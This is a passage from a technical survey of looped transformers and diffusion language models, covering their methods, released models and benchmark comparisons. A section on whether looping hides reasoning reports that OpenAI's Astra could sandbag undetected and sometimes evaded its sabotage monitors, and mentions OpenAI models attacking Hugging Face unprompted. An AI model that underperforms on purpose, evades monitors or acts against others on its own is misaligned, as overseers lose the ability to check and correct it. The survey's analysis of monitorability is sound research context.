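LoopFormer lets the user choose how many passes to run. The model is trained on both the full sequence of passes and a randomly chosen shorter one, and its layers also receive as inputs how far the process has got and how large the next step is. Training this way takes about 1.5 times the usual computation. When *LoopFormer* (2026) cut training from 50,000 steps to 34,000 to match the baselines' computation, the model performed about as well as they did.

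Parallel Loop Transformers reduce the waiting time by running all the passes at once. This is possible because the second pass for a token uses the first pass's result for the previous token, which is already available. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, so this helps mainly when the chip is serving a single user and most of its arithmetic units are idle. Ekbote and colleagues found that the original version lost much of the benefit of looping. They recovered it by normalizing the current token and the earlier result separately before adding them. Another fix, *InfuseLoop* (2026), closed 52% to 61% of the gap in loss between parallel and ordinary looping.

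A third approach skips most of the passes. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) fits a simple formula to predict the state just before the last pass, then runs only that pass. In tests of four looped models, including a research version of Inkling 2 Mini, this matched or beat three full passes in 7 of 12 settings and fell at most 2.78 percentage points short in the others. Each test had 144 questions, so 2.78 points is four questions, and small differences could easily be due to chance. The tasks were also fairly short, and extra passes may matter more on problems with long chains of steps.

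Looping requires especially heavy computation on long texts, because every pass repeats the attention over all earlier tokens. *LT2* (2026) replaces ordinary attention with two kinds that need less computation. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. Looping may partly make up for what these methods lose, since each pass can refine the summary or use information from further back in the text. A mixture of the two reportedly matched the quality of a standard looped transformer, with computation that grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Another version, which kept a few layers of full attention, did better than the standard one.

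LoopCD doesn't make looping cheaper but tries to get better answers out of passes that the model has already run. It compares the prediction after an early pass with the one after the last pass and favours tokens whose probability has risen. A typical rule of this kind is

score = log p(late) + α × [log p(late) − log p(early)]

Suppose token A has a probability of 45% after both passes, while token B rises from 20% to 40%. Ordinary decoding would usually pick A. With α = 1, A scores -0.80 and B scores -0.22, so the method picks B. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reports improvements on mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests for four families of looped models, including Ouro, Huginn and Parcae. A separate paper, *LoopCD* (2026), uses the same name for a similar method and warns that such rules can favour tokens that are unlikely even after the last pass.

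### Adding loops to a finished model

The easiest way to make a looped model is to repeat some layers of an existing one, which requires no further training. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes the repetition as a list of which layer to run at each step, for example 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that repeating layers can work because the middle layers of many models are partly redundant. Earlier studies had found that deleting or repeating some of them does little harm. The paper treats the layers as small steps along a smooth path and uses methods from numerical integration to decide how much each repeat should change the model's internal state. It reports improvements with no change to the weights.

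*Closing the Loop* found that repeatedly applying all the layers of Qwen3-1.7B did not improve its answers by itself. It solved this with some further training, one learned number that mixes the original token back in at each pass, and a change to how the model learns when to stop. The looped version then beat the original on most benchmarks after both had the same extra training. Zhu and colleagues converted Qwen3.5-0.8B in a similar way and trained it on 100 billion more tokens. It reached the final loss of an ordinary copy with about 1.4 times fewer tokens on average, but again used more computation per token.

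*There Is No Free Loop* proposes two tests for loops that developers add after training. First, the looped model should outperform the same model with identical training and no loop. Second, it should outperform the best other use of the same inference computation. Repeating 6 of 24 layers once adds about 25% to the arithmetic per token, and that computation could instead go toward a longer chain of thought. A training-free loop that improves on the original model has passed only the first test.

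## Looped models in public use

Most of the looped models described so far are research models, but in the second half of 2026 companies began to offer looped models as products. The first was Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July that runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, uses it as the simplest example of the design. According to a Chinese translation of that article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, the developers found that a third pass improved the model, but not by enough to justify the extra computation. Sharing one KV cache between the two passes halved the cache size but made the model worse, so they kept separate caches.

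Three larger releases followed in the autumn:

| Model | Date (2026) | Layers stored | Layers that repeat | Layer applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | July | 22 | all 22, twice | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 24 | 12, three times | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | 78 | 28, twice | 106 |

Each of these models also differs from its rivals in data, training and design, so a high score is weak evidence that looping helps. The useful evidence comes from the few cases where a developer changed little besides the number of passes.

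### Inkling 2 Mini

Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini is a mixture of experts with 26.4 billion weights, of which 3.4 billion are active for each token. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes four blocks of six layers, where the first and last blocks run once and the middle two run three times. Counting the repeats, each token uses 5.4 billion weights. The two extra passes add 2 billion, so about 1 billion of the active weights are inside the loop.

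The lab trained and stores most of the weights in the 4-bit NVFP4 format, so they lose no precision to later rounding. The last four layers use an 8-bit format. The model takes up about 20 GB, an average of 6 bits per weight.

Thinking Machines Lab reports a score of 48.2% on the software engineering test DeepSWE v1.1 and says that no other open model with fewer than 100 billion weights scores as high. Qwen3.8 27B scored 30.1% in PrismML's tests, though possibly with a different setup. On other coding tests, Qwen3.8 27B scores higher.

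According to Constantin, the lab also trained a version without loops, which cost 7.5% less to train but needed 2.4 times as much computation at run time to match the looped one. *There Is No Free Loop* calls for comparing looping with other uses of inference computation, and this result, which favors looping, is close to that comparison. If the unlooped version also had 3.4 billion active weights and matched the looped one by generating longer answers, it must have generated about 3.8 times as many tokens.

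The two versions differed only slightly in training computation, although looping from the start would have raised the computation per token by 59%. The lab may have switched the loops on only for the last seventh or so of training, or the two versions may have differed in other ways. The comparison comes from the developer, and its multiplier of 2.4 for inference computation is far larger than any in the controlled experiments, which mostly measured loss. The multiplier may hold for long reasoning tasks and not for much else.

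On a laptop, reading the same weights repeatedly slows the model down, and the lab's speed charts account for this. The charts show theoretical maximum speeds for one user with 16-bit weights and a memory bandwidth of 614 GB per second. The maximum for Inkling 2 Mini is 57 tokens per second, compared with 11 for Qwen3.8 27B. Without the repeated reads, Inkling 2 Mini's maximum would be 90.

### The same weights with more passes

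Alongside the main model, the lab released a research version that can run with different numbers of passes. Varying the number of passes is a much cleaner experiment than comparing products, because the weights, training data and size stay the same.

The lab first measured the model's "no-CoT time horizon", which is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time without writing out any reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to estimate this horizon. The researchers time people who solve the questions with a calculator, pencil and paper, or use another model's estimate where they have no human times. As a check, they count the fewest reasoning tokens that an older reasoning model, o3-mini, needs to get each question right in eight attempts.

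The variable-loop model's horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 with three. More passes also improved its scores on two long-context tests, but not on four tests of factual knowledge, two of them about images. The factual-knowledge results agree with the Ouro team's experiments on invented facts. Inkling 2 Mini makes up for some of its missing knowledge by searching. The lab reports that the model leads open models of similar size on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, which test web research.

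On a benchmark of serial reasoning, where each step depends on the one before, the model kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in training. This doesn't necessarily contradict the levelling-off that Prairie and colleagues found, since they measured average loss on ordinary text, where predicting most words doesn't take ten steps of reasoning.

The experiment's one-pass setting may be a poor stand-in for an ordinary model. Training had to make the same weights work at every depth, and a model trained only to run once might have exceeded 16 seconds. The rise from 16 to 37 seconds is therefore probably an upper estimate of what looping adds.

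### The comparison with Qwen3.8 27B

The figure that people quote most often comes from an independent tester. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives the model 20 points on the company's Intelligence Index, level with Qwen3.8 27B:

| Per index task | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | about 152,000 | about 110,000 |
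| Weights used per token | 5.4 billion | 27 billion |
| Cost | $0.59 | $3.53 |
| Time | 9.0 minutes | 38.2 minutes |

Inkling generates 38% more tokens but, according to Artificial Analysis, uses about 2.8 times less computation. The company estimates computation by multiplying active parameters by tokens, but its published figures give a ratio of (27 × 110) / (5.4 × 152), or about 3.6. Rounding can't explain the difference. A comparison with Nanbeige4.3-33B is off by almost the same factor, with a stated ratio of about 5 and a calculated ratio of 6.3. Artificial Analysis probably used a larger parameter count for Inkling than the one it published. About 6.9 billion active parameters would produce both stated ratios. Doubling the 3.4 billion, because looping doubles the number of layer applications, would give 6.8 billion. This explanation is only a guess, but it suggests that 3.6 is the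 better estimate.

The proxy also omits the processing of input tokens and the attention over earlier text, and looping increases the compute needed for that attention. At Inkling's price of $0.50 per million output tokens, 152,000 tokens cost less than 8 cents, so the other 51 cents must be for input. That pays for at least 3.4 million input tokens per task, and more if many of them were cached.

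Neither ratio measures looping, because Qwen3.8 27B is a dense model and Inkling is a mixture of experts. Without loops, Inkling would use 3.4 billion weights per token, about an eighth of what Qwen uses. The loops increase Inkling's number by 59%, so they are worthwhile only if they improve the answers or make them at least 37% shorter.

The lab also trained the model differently, cutting two-thirds of Inkling's experts partway through training and then retraining the model on a trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model. Some of the small model's capability presumably comes from the larger one. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026), the release also includes a drafter for speculative decoding, which speeds up generation whether or not the main model loops.

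A fairer comparison would be with an unlooped mixture-of-experts model that has about 3 to 5 billion active weights. The lab's charts include two, Gemma 4 26B A4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but they differ from the looped model in training as well as in looping. The lab's own unlooped version remains the best comparison for isolating the loop's effect, even though the lab ran that comparison itself.

Inkling needs less computation and time than Qwen, but not less memory. The two models have nearly the same number of weights, and Qwen in NVFP4 would take about 15 GB, compared with 20 GB for Inkling. GPT-6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, has a similar level of ability and costs less to use than Inkling. Artificial Analysis lists it at 28 points and $0.15 per task.

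### GLM-5.4

The Chinese lab Z.ai says its new flagship model, GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, is comparable in intelligence to models with 2 to 3 trillion. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, points out that Z.ai's announcement contained no benchmark scores for the model.

Z.ai didn't train GLM-5.4 from scratch. It took the finished GLM-5 base model, made layers 27 to 54 run twice, and continued training. Three changes made this work:

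- A gate decides, for each token and each pass, how much of the new result to write into the internal state. Without it, the numbers grew from pass to pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike any they had seen in training.
- The second pass reuses the first pass's KV cache and adds only a window of 128 tokens of its own. The saving matters a great deal for a model that accepts a million tokens.
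- The second pass also reuses the first pass's choice of which earlier tokens to attend to. Z.ai reports that choosing again gives nearly identical results.

The evidence comes from a smaller model with 30 billion weights. Z.ai compared a looped and an unlooped version with the same number of weights, and used about 10% more training computation in total for the looped one:

| Test | Unlooped | Looped |
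|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.6 | 56.3 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.3 | 47.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.2 | 53.5 |

The gains are large for 10% more training, and the largest is in mathematics. But as Maier says, the test didn't hold computation equal, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. The looped models also take more computation to run. In the flagship, repeating layers increases the number of layer applications from 78 to 106, or by 36%. If the small model repeats the same share of its layers, its answers took 16% to 33% more computation even though they were 2% to 15% shorter.

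Looping alone is very unlikely to produce the equivalent of 2 to 3 trillion weights. If every repeated layer were as good as a new one, and the weights were spread evenly over the layers, GLM-5.4 would match a model with about 1 trillion weights. The exponent that Schwethelm and colleagues measured for plain loops gives about 850 billion. Their law describes loss in small dense models, and the effect on reasoning could well be larger. Still, most of a threefold advantage would have to come from better data and training, or from comparing GLM-5.4 with weak large models.

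By 27 November, the only result for the flagship was a chart in which it won 51.1% of comparisons with its predecessor, GLM-5.3, and lost 23.1%. Z.ai had not released the weights or stated the tasks, sample size or judging method. Maier mentions early outside coding tests in which GLM-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, took about four times as long as a competitor. Z.ai admits that the model tends towards very long stretches of self-correction. Until someone else tests the model, the threefold claim should have no weight in a forecast.

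### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The claim that GPT-6 Astra uses looping comes from The Information's 1 September report, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, recounts the report and OpenAI's reaction. Several OpenAI researchers complained that the report caused undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, but they did not deny that Astra uses it.

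The only number comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said, according to 华尔街见闻, that the computation graph of current frontier models, including Astra, is no more than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Depth here means the number of calculations that must happen one after another to produce a token.

Outsiders can infer less from that limit than it seems, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count. They also can't infer the number of passes, since a model with 100 layers reaches a depth of 200 if it runs every layer twice or if it runs half of them three times and the rest once. An ordinary model with 200 layers is just as deep. Total depth is still more useful than the number of passes for judging how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.2-3B are also twice as deep as they would be without loops.

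Commentators disagree about whether looping reduces the computation Astra needs. Kahn writes that the method requires less computing power for each prompt. The brokerage Huatai Securities expects looping to increase computation per token and with it the demand for chips, as reported in 第一财经's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026). Huatai is right about computation per token, so Kahn can be right about the whole prompt only if the answers become short enough or a smaller looped model replaces a larger ordinary one.

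OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a computer-use test at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The same announcement credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so no one outside the company can tell how much of the gain, if any, is due to loops.

### Does looping hide reasoning?

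Companies check AI agents partly by reading their chains of thought, usually with another model. This works because a model has to write out some of its reasoning to solve hard problems. Within a transformer, information from one token can reach later tokens only by moving up through the layers, so the number of layer applications limits how many steps in a row the model can take before it has to write something down and read it back.

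Looping raises that limit. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has proposed a way to measure this hidden depth so that developers can consider it when deciding what to train. The measure separates today's models quite sharply from designs that pass their internal state from token to token without turning it into text. Such models could reason privately for the whole length of a text, which is far more than Inkling 2 Mini can do with its 48 layer applications.

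Safety researchers nevertheless reacted strongly to the report about Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research warned that the shift could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that chains of thought had been one of the only ways to reconstruct an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and adding more and more passes.

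Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that it hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

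Looping may not have caused this trend. In a post that Kahn quotes, Pachocki attributes it to "reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Pachocki (2026) gives several of these reasons in *An Alien Mind*: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything.

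Raschka also rejects the idea that looping is to blame. According to 华尔街见闻, Raschka argues that stronger models need less scratch work because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, but nobody concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable.

This explains shorter reasoning well, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol "across most output token lengths". If Astra's outputs reveal less than Sol's at the same length, brevity can't be the whole cause. Looping isn't necessarily the cause either, since all of Pachocki's reasons would have the same effect.

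Of the measurements here, only Thinking Machines Lab's vary the number of loops alone, and they support parts of both positions. The variable-loop model's chain of thought became shorter as the number of passes rose, so looping alone can shorten written reasoning. The unwritten time horizon more than doubled, but only to half a minute of human work, which is very little to hide. The text also stayed legible throughout, and scores on agentic sabotage tests did not trend upward. However, the model is small and may lack the skill to sabotage anything covertly at any number of passes. The same experiment on a model of Astra's size would be far more informative.

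If written reasoning does become less useful, monitors could try to read the internal state after each pass instead, but the results can be misleading. In an early attempt, *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a looped model with only 2.3 million weights on a task whose input sometimes leaked the reward, then fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to its state at every pass. The probes worked perfectly, but so did probes on the model before that training and probes on the raw input. This showed that the probes had detected the leak in the prompt rather than anything the model did with it.

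The precedent that worries safety researchers matters more if additional passes keep improving performance. In the controlled experiments at equal computation, two passes usually did best, which gives companies little reason to use many more with present designs. However, the variable-loop model improved steadily up to ten passes on serial reasoning, which suggests that more passes can be useful. Z.ai plans to vary the number of passes so that harder tokens get more, and the reasoning behind those tokens is the most important for a monitor to read.

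## Diffusion-based text generation

Diffusion language models do extra arithmetic on each token, as looped models do, but in parallel rather than sequentially. They process a whole stretch of text at once and generate several tokens in each pass. This suits a chip serving a single user, since most of its arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle while weights load from memory. The fastest diffusion models now write more than 1,000 tokens per second, but they usually sacrifice some accuracy for speed, and their speed advantage shrinks as more users share the chip.

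### Learning to restore missing text

Diffusion first became popular in image generation, where a model learns to remove noise from pictures and then makes new ones by starting from pure noise. Most text versions use masks, special tokens that mark a gap, in place of noise. One step of training a masked diffusion model works like this:

1. The training program draws a random share t between 0 and 1.
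2. It replaces each token of a text with a mask, with probability t.
3. The model predicts all the missing tokens in a single pass, using the text on both sides of each gap.
4. The program computes the loss and adjusts the weights.

The loss covers only the masked tokens, and the program divides it by the share:

loss = (1 ÷ t) × Σ −ln p(correct token)

Suppose a text has ten tokens and t is 0.2, so two tokens are masked. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their negative log probabilities sum to 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08, and dividing by t gives a loss of 10.4. The division multiplies the sum by five, which scales it from two tokens to all ten. Without it, heavily masked texts would dominate training simply because they have more masked tokens.

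When t is small, the weighting gives a few tokens very large weights, so the loss fluctuates from batch to batch. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (Fu, Whalen et al., 2026) reduced this problem by averaging over all the tokens in a batch at once instead of averaging within each text first. That change alone raised the model's average score on coding and mathematics from 54.2% to 56.4%.

### Fixing several tokens per pass

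To write an answer, the model starts from a row of masks and predicts every position. A sampler, the rule that decides which predictions to keep, then fixes those above some level of confidence, such as 90%. If no prediction is that certain, it fixes the most certain one. In this invented example, the model answers the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" with eight tokens:

| Pass | Text after the pass | Tokens fixed |
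|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Eiffel Tower _ _ _ _ _ | 3 |
| 2 | The Eiffel Tower _ in Paris _ _ | 2 |
| 3 | The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris , France | 3 |

An autoregressive model would need eight passes. The diffusion model needs three, or 2.7 tokens per pass.

When a diffusion model fills in several positions at once, it predicts each one without knowing what the sampler will choose at the others. Suppose the answer is a large American city, and the model considers "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely. The first position is then "New" or "Los" with equal probability, and the second is "York" or "Angeles". If the sampler draws both at once, half of the answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". An autoregressive model avoids these mismatches because it has already written "New" by the time it chooses the next word.

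A confidence threshold makes such clashes rare. If two predictions are each at least 95% certain, both are right at least 90% of the time. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a more flexible rule, used in Google's open diffusion model. The sampler ranks positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.69 for a coin toss. It accepts positions one by one, starting with the most certain, and stops once their total entropy exceeds 0.1. It can therefore accept one half of the city's name but never both halves in the same pass.

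DiffusionGemma also starts from random tokens instead of masks. It can change any token in the stretch of text it is generating, whereas a basic masked model can't change a token once it has filled it in. In one test, the models had to give the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² before their reasoning. The ordinary Gemma 4 model wrote -1, worked through the calculation and then had to correct its answer. DiffusionGemma also began with -1, but changed it to -15 and then to the correct -25 as it refined the reasoning that followed, within five passes.

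### Why models write in blocks

The first large diffusion language models worked on the whole text at once. Every token could attend to every other, so choosing one token changed the keys and values of all the rest. The models therefore couldn't reuse cached keys and values, and had to process the prompt and the whole answer again on each pass.

Peng and colleagues measured the consequences with LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025. LLaDA gives its best answers when it makes about one pass per output token. With a 40-token prompt and a 256-token answer, each pass covers 296 positions, so the model does roughly 300 times as much arithmetic per token as an autoregressive one. They cite a comparison in which Llama 3 8B generated text 13.7 times as fast. Lengthening the prompt to 920 tokens cut LLaDA's speed by about 75% for short answers and Llama's by about 10%.

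Block diffusion solves most of this problem. The model writes a block of, say, 32 or 256 tokens by diffusion, freezes it, and moves on to the next. Tokens attend in both directions within a block, but earlier blocks never change, so the model can cache their keys and values as usual. DiffusionGemma takes about 12 passes through the network to write a block, then one more to fill the cache. Because finished blocks are frozen, the model can't correct mistakes in them, just as an autoregressive model can't correct earlier tokens.

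### From LLaDA to Mercury 3

*DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) describes LLaDA as the first diffusion language model with billions of parameters and as comparable to Llama 3.1 8B. LLaDA now lags well behind Qwen3-8B, averaging 37.2% against 62.8% on ten benchmarks that Fu and colleagues ran. It solves none of the problems from two years of the AIME mathematics competition.

The commercial counterpart was Mercury, a closed model from the company Inception, also introduced in 2025. Its successor, Mercury 2, released in February 2026, is good evidence that diffusion models can be strong at mathematics and programming. In Google's tests for the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, it scored 91.7% on AIME 2026 and 79.4% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, both slightly above Gemma 4 26B. It scored lower than Gemma on graduate-level science, at 75.2% against 82.3%. Google estimated its speed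 through the public service at about 600 tokens per second.

Inception has since released two more versions of Mercury. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports a speed of 1,107 tokens per second and compares the model to low-cost models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Mercury 3 followed on 20 October 2026 (Constantin, *Inception's Mercury 3*, 2026). According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, Mercury 3 is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury and just as fast, at 1,068 tokens per second. It outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks while running 4 to 8 times faster.

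These releases show that diffusion works in larger models than LLaDA. They are less useful for measuring efficiency, because a service's speed depends on how many chips run each copy of the model and how many users share each chip. A model 40 times larger but equally fast must offset its size somehow, perhaps by running on newer chips, using more of them, or activating only some of its weights.

### A matched comparison from NVIDIA

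Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, the model family by Fu and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison because the same weights can write either way. The team started from the Ministral 3 models, trained them further as autoregressive models on a trillion tokens, and then trained them on both tasks for 300 billion more:

loss = L(next token) + 0.3 × L(diffusion)

The best-known result is that the 8-billion-weight version writes 2.57 tokens per pass in diffusion mode and averages 63.18%, slightly above Qwen3-8B's 62.75%. But Qwen3-8B had different training, and all the models ran without a long chain of thought, which rules out the setting in which Qwen3 is strongest. The model's own autoregressive mode is the better baseline:

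| Weights | Autoregressive mode | Diffusion mode | Tokens per pass in diffusion mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 55.50% | 52.90% | 1.91 |
| 8 billion | 63.61% | 63.18% | 2.57 |
| 14 billion | 67.46% | 66.51% | 2.74 |

Generating tokens in parallel lowers the smallest model's score by 2.6 points and the other models' scores by less than one point. Larger models also finalize more tokens per pass, probably because they predict upcoming tokens better.

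Left-to-right training helped diffusion. In a shorter experiment, adding the next-token loss raised the average score in diffusion mode from 62.8% to 70.3%. Language has a strong natural order, and a model trained only to fill random gaps uses part of its capacity to learn orders in which nobody writes.

To estimate how much speed a better sampler could add, Fu and colleagues also simulated a perfect one, given advance information about which predictions match the text the model would produce by fixing one token at a time. With blocks of 32 tokens, it fixed 7.6 tokens per step on average, compared with about 3 for the usual confidence threshold. The number ranged from 3.5 for role play to more than 10 for code. No real sampler has this information, so 7.6 is an upper limit. Larger blocks lowered accuracy, from 65.4% with blocks of 8 to 61.8% with blocks of 32.

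### DiffusionGemma

Google released DiffusionGemma in June 2026. It converted the already trained Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, in two stages. Google first trained the model to restore blocks of 256 tokens in which some tokens had been replaced with random ones. It then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers while teaching the model to finish in fewer passes.

The conversion used less than 10% as many training tokens as Gemma 4. The share of computation may differ, and the figure excludes the training of the original model, which the conversion requires. Still, a company that already has a good autoregressive model can produce a diffusion version with fairly little additional training.

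The converted model can still write one token at a time, which helps to separate the causes of its lower scores:

| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
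| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service with tools) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (technical support with tools) | 43.0 | 33.8 | 28.1 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 303 | 204 | 1,479 |
| Tokens per answer | 7,207 | 5,184 | 4,001 |

On AIME 2026, the share of wrong answers rises from 11.7% to 30.9%. The conversion accounts for 4 of the 19 points lost, and writing in parallel accounts for the other 15. On customer service, most of the loss comes from the conversion, since 10 of the 14 points are lost even when the model writes one token at a time. Shorter answers may explain part of both losses, because the second training stage made the model concise and long reasoning usually helps on hard problems. In rare cases, the model also gets stuck repeating a word.

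Dividing tokens by speed gives about 2.7 seconds for an average DiffusionGemma answer, compared with 24 seconds for Gemma 4. A simpler way to get faster answers is to switch off Gemma 4's chain of thought. It then writes about 1,800 tokens in 6 seconds and still beats DiffusionGemma on all six tests in the table, scoring 80.0 on AIME 2026, for example. DiffusionGemma does better on a few other tests, including the airline version of the customer service test (69 against 51). For many uses, then, the choice is between 2.7 seconds and 6 seconds with somewhat better answers, so the gain is much smaller than the ratio of token speeds.

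DiffusionGemma's speed also depends on the text it is generating, because it stops refining a block once its predictions are stable and nearly certain. This takes about 9 passes for school mathematics (1,866 tokens per second) and 17 for competitive programming (951 tokens per second). Filling in a rigid format or making a small correction to existing code can take only two or three passes.

### One user and many

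The speedup from diffusion depends on two quantities:

speedup = tokens fixed per pass ÷ how many times longer each pass takes

On an H100 serving one user with 8-bit numbers, DiffusionGemma takes 13.6 milliseconds for a pass over 256 positions, while Gemma 4 takes about 4.9 milliseconds to generate one token. Each diffusion pass takes 2.8 times as long but finalizes 19.7 tokens on average, so DiffusionGemma generates text 7.1 times as fast. Gemma 4 reaches 303 tokens per second when it uses its built-in drafting of extra tokens, which reduces DiffusionGemma's speedup to 4.8.

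A pass over 256 positions takes longer than a pass over one, although it would not if memory were the only limit. Part of the extra time comes from fetching more experts. A single token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, while a block of 256 tokens uses about 84. Neighbouring tokens evidently tend to share experts, since random choices would use practically all 128. A dense model would not need this extra fetching. Attention and the choice of tokens also take longer.

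DiffusionGemma needs about 13 passes per block, including the one that fills the cache, so it does about 13 times as much arithmetic per token as Gemma 4. Google DeepMind describes the method as moving the bottleneck from memory bandwidth to computation, which helps only while the chip has spare computing capacity.

In Google's own measurements, DiffusionGemma has higher total throughput than Gemma 4 with drafting up to about 32 simultaneous requests, after which Gemma 4 leads. In earlier tests by Peng and colleagues, block diffusion lost its lead beyond two to four requests. The main reason for the difference is probably the number of tokens fixed per pass. Peng and colleagues' diffusion model ran about three times as fast as it did with one token per pass, whereas DiffusionGemma fixes about 20 tokens per pass. Google had not yet tuned its software for large batches, so the crossover point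 could rise. LLaDA, which has no cache, gained nothing from larger batches.

Long contexts may favour diffusion even when many users are served at once, because DiffusionGemma reads each user's KV cache once for about every 20 tokens it generates, while an autoregressive model reads it for every token. Google's researchers raise this possibility for AI agents but have not tested it under realistic traffic. Their batch measurements used prompts of 4,096 tokens, which is short for an agent.

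### Training a model to need fewer passes

Simply running fewer passes does not work well. After its first training stage, DiffusionGemma kept improving as the number of passes per block rose to 192, and it often fell into repetitive loops when limited to 48. Distillation trains a student model to reach the same result as its teacher in fewer passes. Peng and colleagues describe an early version, progressive distillation, which repeatedly halves the number of passes, for example from 64 to 32 to 16.

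Consistency training skips the intermediate stages. The teacher writes a text in many passes, and the student learns to make the same predictions from an early, heavily masked state as from a later one. In the Eiffel Tower example, the student would learn to fill in "stands in Paris, France" straight after the first pass. *CDLM* (2025) applies this within blocks and gives the student block-by-block attention so it can use an exact KV cache. This sped up generation at competitive accuracy in mathematics and coding. A separate method with the same abbreviation, *Consistent Diffusion Language Models* (2026), trains the model to give consistent predictions whichever path it takes from masks to text.

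This kind of training, used in DiffusionGemma's second stage, raised the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20. The stage also rewarded good answers, which raised the average score on science and programming by 10 points. After training, the model assigned higher probabilities to its top predictions, which makes clashes between tokens predicted in the same pass less likely. For example, if the model always answers "New York", it cannot combine halves of two different city names. The training probably also makes the text less varied, which matters little in mathematics but more in fiction.

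### Diffusion drafts with an autoregressive check

A diffusion model can also speed up a large autoregressive model without replacing it, by drafting tokens for speculative decoding. Suppose the draft has 15 tokens and the large model would have chosen the same first five but a different sixth. The program keeps the five, adds the large model's sixth token, and discards the rest, so one check yields six tokens. As *DynaDFlash* (2026) explains, if the large model always picks its most likely token, the output is the same as without drafting. If it samples at random, a different acceptance rule preserves its probabilities. Output quality therefore matches the large model's, apart from tiny numerical differences between processing one token and several at once.

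The speed follows from a simple formula:

time per token = (drafting time + checking time) ÷ tokens gained per check

An autoregressive drafter needs one pass for each token it drafts, so developers keep it extremely small, often with a single layer, and its guesses soon become inaccurate. DFlash, by Chen and colleagues, drafts with a small diffusion model that fills in 15 masks in one pass, which leaves time for five layers. The drafter also receives internal results from several layers of the large model, which already contain hints about later tokens. Without these results, the speedup was only about two- to threefold.

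On Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, DFlash made generation 4.9 times as fast on average, and 4.1 times with random sampling. Predictable text gains most. In one comparison, the speedup was 4.7 on mathematics but 2.4 on ordinary conversation. Chen and colleagues also measured the speedup with up to 32 users on a B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip. EAGLE-3 is a leading autoregressive drafter, here with 60 draft tokens:

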